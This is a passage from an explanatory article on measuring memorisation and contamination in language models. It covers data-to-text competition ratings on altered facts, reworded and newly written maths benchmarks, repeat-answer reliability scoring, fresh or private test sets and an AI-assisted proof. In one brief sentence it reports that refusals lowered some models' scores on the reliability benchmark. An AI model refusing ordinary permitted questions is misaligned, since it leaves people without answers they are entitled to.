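| DCU-NLG-Small (rules, then T5) | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 | 5.26 | 4.91 | 5.11 |
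| RDFpyrealb (rules only) | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 | 4.32 | 4.38 | 4.62 |

The five systems that use a language model did slightly worse without familiar facts. Their average rating for adding nothing to the input was 5.35 on factual inputs, 4.90 on counterfactual ones and 5.01 on fictional ones. Their average rating for stating everything in the input was 5.35, 5.15 and 5.17 respectively.

RDFpyrealb is a useful control because it consists of hand-written rules and stores no facts about Obama or anyone else. Its ratings hardly fell, and its grammar ratings rose. If the raters had simply marked down strange content, they should have marked down this system's texts too. At least part of the drop therefore seems to come from the language models.

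That part isn't necessarily due to memorisation. The five systems' grammar ratings also fell by about 0.35 points, and a lack of memorised facts shouldn't make a text less grammatical. The models may write more clumsily about unusual material. This could also have lowered the content ratings, since Sedoc and colleagues found that human raters' scores for content and style tended to rise and fall together.

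Nobody rated human-written texts for the counterfactual or fictional inputs. Human-written references for ToTTo's tables also got lower ratings when the headers were unfamiliar, so human-written texts for these inputs might have got lower ratings too.

### Three years online

For the same five systems, the average rating for adding nothing beyond the input was 5.29 on WebNLG's factual inputs and 5.41 on the new ones from Wikidata, so the systems had no visible advantage from WebNLG having been online for three years.

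This is weak evidence that exposure to WebNLG was harmless. The inputs from Wikidata were new, but most of the facts in them weren't, because Wikipedia covers many of the same people and the models had presumably trained on it. Human raters also had little reason to reward systems for reciting WebNLG's human-written reference texts. On the criterion of adding nothing to the input, they gave those texts only 5.05, a lower score than they gave five of the seven systems that entered the WebNLG half.

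BLEU rewards recitation. Mille and colleagues had people write a new reference for each of the 180 WebNLG inputs. When they replaced one old reference per input with the new one, DCU-NLG-PBN's BLEU score fell from 32.5 to 29.1. DCU-NLG-Small, part of which had been fine-tuned on WebNLG using BLEU, fell from 29.2 to 27.0. Scores for four of the other five systems rose by 1.8 to 4.1 points, and RDFpyrealb's hardly changed. The two falls would be expected if those systems were fitted to WebNLG's wording, but DipInfo-UniTo had also been fine-tuned on WebNLG, and its score rose. Checking with new references still takes little work, because it needs only one new text per input and no new outputs.

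BLEU was not useful for comparing the versions. On the Wikidata inputs, almost every system got higher BLEU scores for counterfactual facts than for true ones, although nearly all the human ratings fell. DCU-NLG-PBN, for example, scored 30.3 on the counterfactual inputs and 24.0 on the factual ones. Sedoc and colleagues suspect a problem with the references but have not found the cause.

### False facts and strange names

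Given the counterfactual triple, in which Lady Gaga's birth year is 1961, a model might write that she was born in 1986. This would be an error on the task and would show that the model had drawn on stored knowledge. But it wouldn't show that the model was unable to read the input, because a model trained to avoid false statements might have read 1961 and corrected it.

The three-version method comes from *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, in which Axelsson and Skantze (2023) looked for contradictions of this kind. They gave ChatGPT 70 inputs in each version, with seven triples per input. When crowdworkers hardly agreed on which facts the texts stated, Axelsson and Skantze checked all 1,470 triples themselves.

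| Input | Stated | Left out | Contradicted | Texts with added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 2 | 17 | 12 of 70 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 | 10 of 70 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 | 9 of 70 |

If ChatGPT had often corrected false facts, it should have contradicted the counterfactual inputs most. It contradicted the factual inputs slightly more often than the counterfactual ones (17 to 12), but that difference could easily be chance. ChatGPT may still correct well-known facts, because these inputs were about randomly chosen people, and a model can't correct the birthplace of someone it has no information about.

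Omissions rose as the inputs became stranger. This may be partly because swapping entities can produce a person whose facts contradict each other. Axelsson and Skantze put dates in a sensible order, but one of their counterfactual people was still born in 1975 and took part in a sporting event in 1970. Anyone describing that person has to leave out a fact or state something impossible.

Invented inputs cause other difficulties. The name "Wonyer Lator" doesn't indicate whether to write "he" or "she", and a birth in the year 4397 leaves the tense unclear. Training on such inputs doesn't necessarily help. OSU CompLing's developers had fine-tuned their model on texts that GPT-4 wrote for factual, counterfactual and fictional inputs, but its rating for adding no information beyond the input fell more on fictional inputs than any other system's.

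Omissions can also come from an earlier step in the system. In DCU-ADAPT-modPB, which entered only the WebNLG half, one model arranged the facts before GPT-4 wrote the text. The system's rating for stating everything fell from 5.42 on factual inputs to 5.21 on counterfactual ones. Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues (2025), in *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM'24 Data-to-Text Task*, examined the intermediate steps and found that the first model had sometimes dropped facts before GPT-4 received them, but they haven't counted how often.

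A more direct test for memorisation is to search the outputs for the true value. If the input gives Lady Gaga's birth year as 1961 and the text says 1986, the model almost certainly supplied the year from memory. An evaluator can first ask the model for her birth year without any input, then run this search only on facts the model knows. Comparing how often the outputs give the true year with how often they give some other year that is not in the input would separate recall from carelessness. Telling the model to follow the input even where it is false would help to rule out deliberate corrections.

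### School mathematics with new numbers

Researchers have altered familiar mathematics test items in a similar way. Most of these early studies used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and filled each one with 50 sets of names and numbers, keeping the steps needed to solve it the same. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the scores on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which made little difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation.

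The new numbers may also have made the problems harder, even though Mirzadeh and colleagues kept them close to the original ranges. The 21 models' results aren't independent evidence, because all the models answered the same 100 problems. If the originals happened to have easier arithmetic than most of their variants, nearly every model would do better on the originals.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the variation between the 50 versions as a sign of fragile reasoning. For Gemma2-9B, the best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, but each score is based on only 100 problems. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, the standard error would be 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 scores would typically be about 18 points apart. Some problems are easier than others, which reduces the expected gap, but a gap of 12 points is still not surprising.

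A model that has memorised the steps of a GSM8K solution can still use them when the numbers change. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, avoided this by having people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. They called the new set GSM1k and took unusual care to match its difficulty:

- They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers.
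- People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
- Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models that gave the GSM8K test set a higher probability also tended to drop more, which is evidence that memorisation was part of the cause. But the best models of the time dropped little or not at all, and even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, dropped 6 points but still solved over half of GSM1k.

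Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models may also have seen GSM8K, but had learned enough arithmetic to do well without it. Mistral Large was the only model from its developer without a drop, and the company had no obvious reason to clean the training data for that model alone. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a small drop doesn't show that a model's training data were clean. Reworded MATH problems gave a much starker result, but the models in that experiment could barely do mathematics to begin with.

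### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses altered items to measure how reliably current models answer easy questions. The benchmark has 136 families of prompts, each with a newly written question and three close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

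Each model answered every prompt six times. If $c$ of the six answers are right, the probability that four answers drawn from them are all right is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

With five right answers, this value is 5/15, or one third, although the model's accuracy on single tries is 83%. A family's score is the product of the values for its four prompts, so it requires 16 right answers.

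| Model | Single tries | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread at random, it would have got 16 answers in a row right $0.978^{16}$, or 70%, of the time. It did better because it failed the same few prompts almost every time and answered nearly all the others correctly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right, and the rest from prompts it got right only sometimes.

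A model that answers a question but fails a close variant has not necessarily memorised the first answer. Kelly and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves, and 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished. Unless the prompts leaked, the models couldn't have memorised the answers to the original questions or their variants. For the 12 best models, the originals and the variants were also about equally difficult.

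Memorisation doesn't explain inconsistency between repeats either, because a firmly memorised answer should come out the same every time. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so an answer can change from one run to the next when the model assigns similar probabilities to several answers.

Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were visual errors, such as miscounting overlapping objects. Some variants also seem harder than others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but made few mistakes on the other three prompts. People make slips too. Individual raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of four people solved.

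In 8% of wrong answers, the model appeared to rely on recall. It solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed. Giving the textbook answer to an altered riddle is similar to writing 1986 when the input says 1961.

The error rates don't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development. Some failures were refusals, which lowered the scores of several Anthropic models by a few points.

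### Questions from after the training data

Some benchmarks replace their questions regularly. LiveCodeBench, from 2024, collects programming contest problems and their publication dates, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems published after its training data end. LiveBench, also from 2024, takes many of its questions from recent sources and updates them over time. Evaluators using either benchmark don't have to invent facts or guess what a model has seen, as long as the developer honestly reports when the training data end.

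Changing the questions makes scores harder to compare. If one model scores 70 on the spring questions and another scores 74 on the autumn ones, the difference may only mean that the autumn questions were easier. For a fair comparison, both models have to answer the same questions, but the older one may no longer be available. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results because Google had withdrawn it and was sending its requests to a newer model.

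Fresh inputs suit data-to-text generation. Mille and colleagues mention a tool that Kasner and Dušek released in 2024, which collects new inputs from public data services. A forecast for next Tuesday, for instance, contains temperatures that no model could have memorised. News about people is less safe, because it repeats old facts that a model may have memorised.

However, the inputs have no references, and Mille and colleagues describe obtaining references as an open problem. In their own competition, the teams submitted their outputs in April 2024, the organisers collected some of the English references at the last minute, and the full human ratings for English appeared in late 2025. By then, the systems were well behind current models. An evaluator can do without references by having people compare each text with its input, but this also takes time and has to be repeated for every new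 system.

### Private and encrypted test sets

Keeping a test set secret protects it for longer and allows every model to answer the same questions. In 2023, Jacovi and colleagues proposed a milder measure, publishing test files only in encrypted form. Web crawlers collect unreadable text, while researchers with the key can still inspect the items. Encryption guards against accidental training on the test, but it doesn't stop a developer who wants to cheat, and the protection ends as soon as somebody posts a readable copy.

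With a fully private set, outsiders can't check the questions. People found the faults in SWE-bench's tasks because they could read them. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 prompts and kept the other 432 private. During development, they discarded 115 of the 251 families that people had found easy, because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or similar problems. They checked the remaining families carefully, but readers have to trust that few such problems are left. Google can also see the private prompts, and its own models are in the ranking, though OpenAI's models took the top two places.

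GSM1k was private too, and Mirzadeh and colleagues listed this as a drawback for other researchers. Zhang and colleagues had promised to release it once three open models of different origins reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest. Keeping a test private until a fixed date protects it while it is useful and lets others check the results afterwards. The GEM organisers similarly published half of their human ratings and delayed the rest.

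Testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's servers, and the developer could then train on them. Zhang and colleagues thought developers usually don't train on such requests, but they kept back a few extra problems that no model had seen. If a later model did much better on the main set than on these, that would suggest a leak, although so few problems can reveal only a large difference.

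### Problems that nobody has solved

An unsolved problem is the extreme case of a fresh test item, because no answer exists for a model to memorise. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. Kelly and colleagues cite the proof, which is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

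Claude could not have recited this proof, because no proof existed before it. Claude will have learned many of the methods and smaller results from its training data, but combining them into a new proof is generalisation in the sense used here. The proof is not evidence of what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge guided the approach.

The proof is also weak evidence of how often a model gets ordinary work right. A proof checker can reject any number of failed attempts, and only one has to succeed. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try. With 500 tries, it has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once, but with four tries, its chance of being right every time is one in a hundred million. Kelly and colleagues contrast achievements like this proof with failures on simple tasks. On their benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 was right on 93.4% of single tries, but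 scored only 73.7% on the measure that requires all 16 answers to be right.

Unsolved problems also make poor benchmarks. When a model fails, nobody knows whether solving the problem was feasible, and there is no human success rate for comparison. Each problem can be used only once, because a published solution soon becomes training material.

Data-to-text generation has no checker as reliable as Lean. A program can look for missing names and numbers, but it can't confirm that a sentence attributes each fact to the right person. A newspaper that publishes a thousand generated texts a day without reading them therefore can't rely on generating several versions of each text and using a strict filter to remove the wrong ones. If the model gets 97% of texts right on a single attempt, about thirty a day will contain errors.
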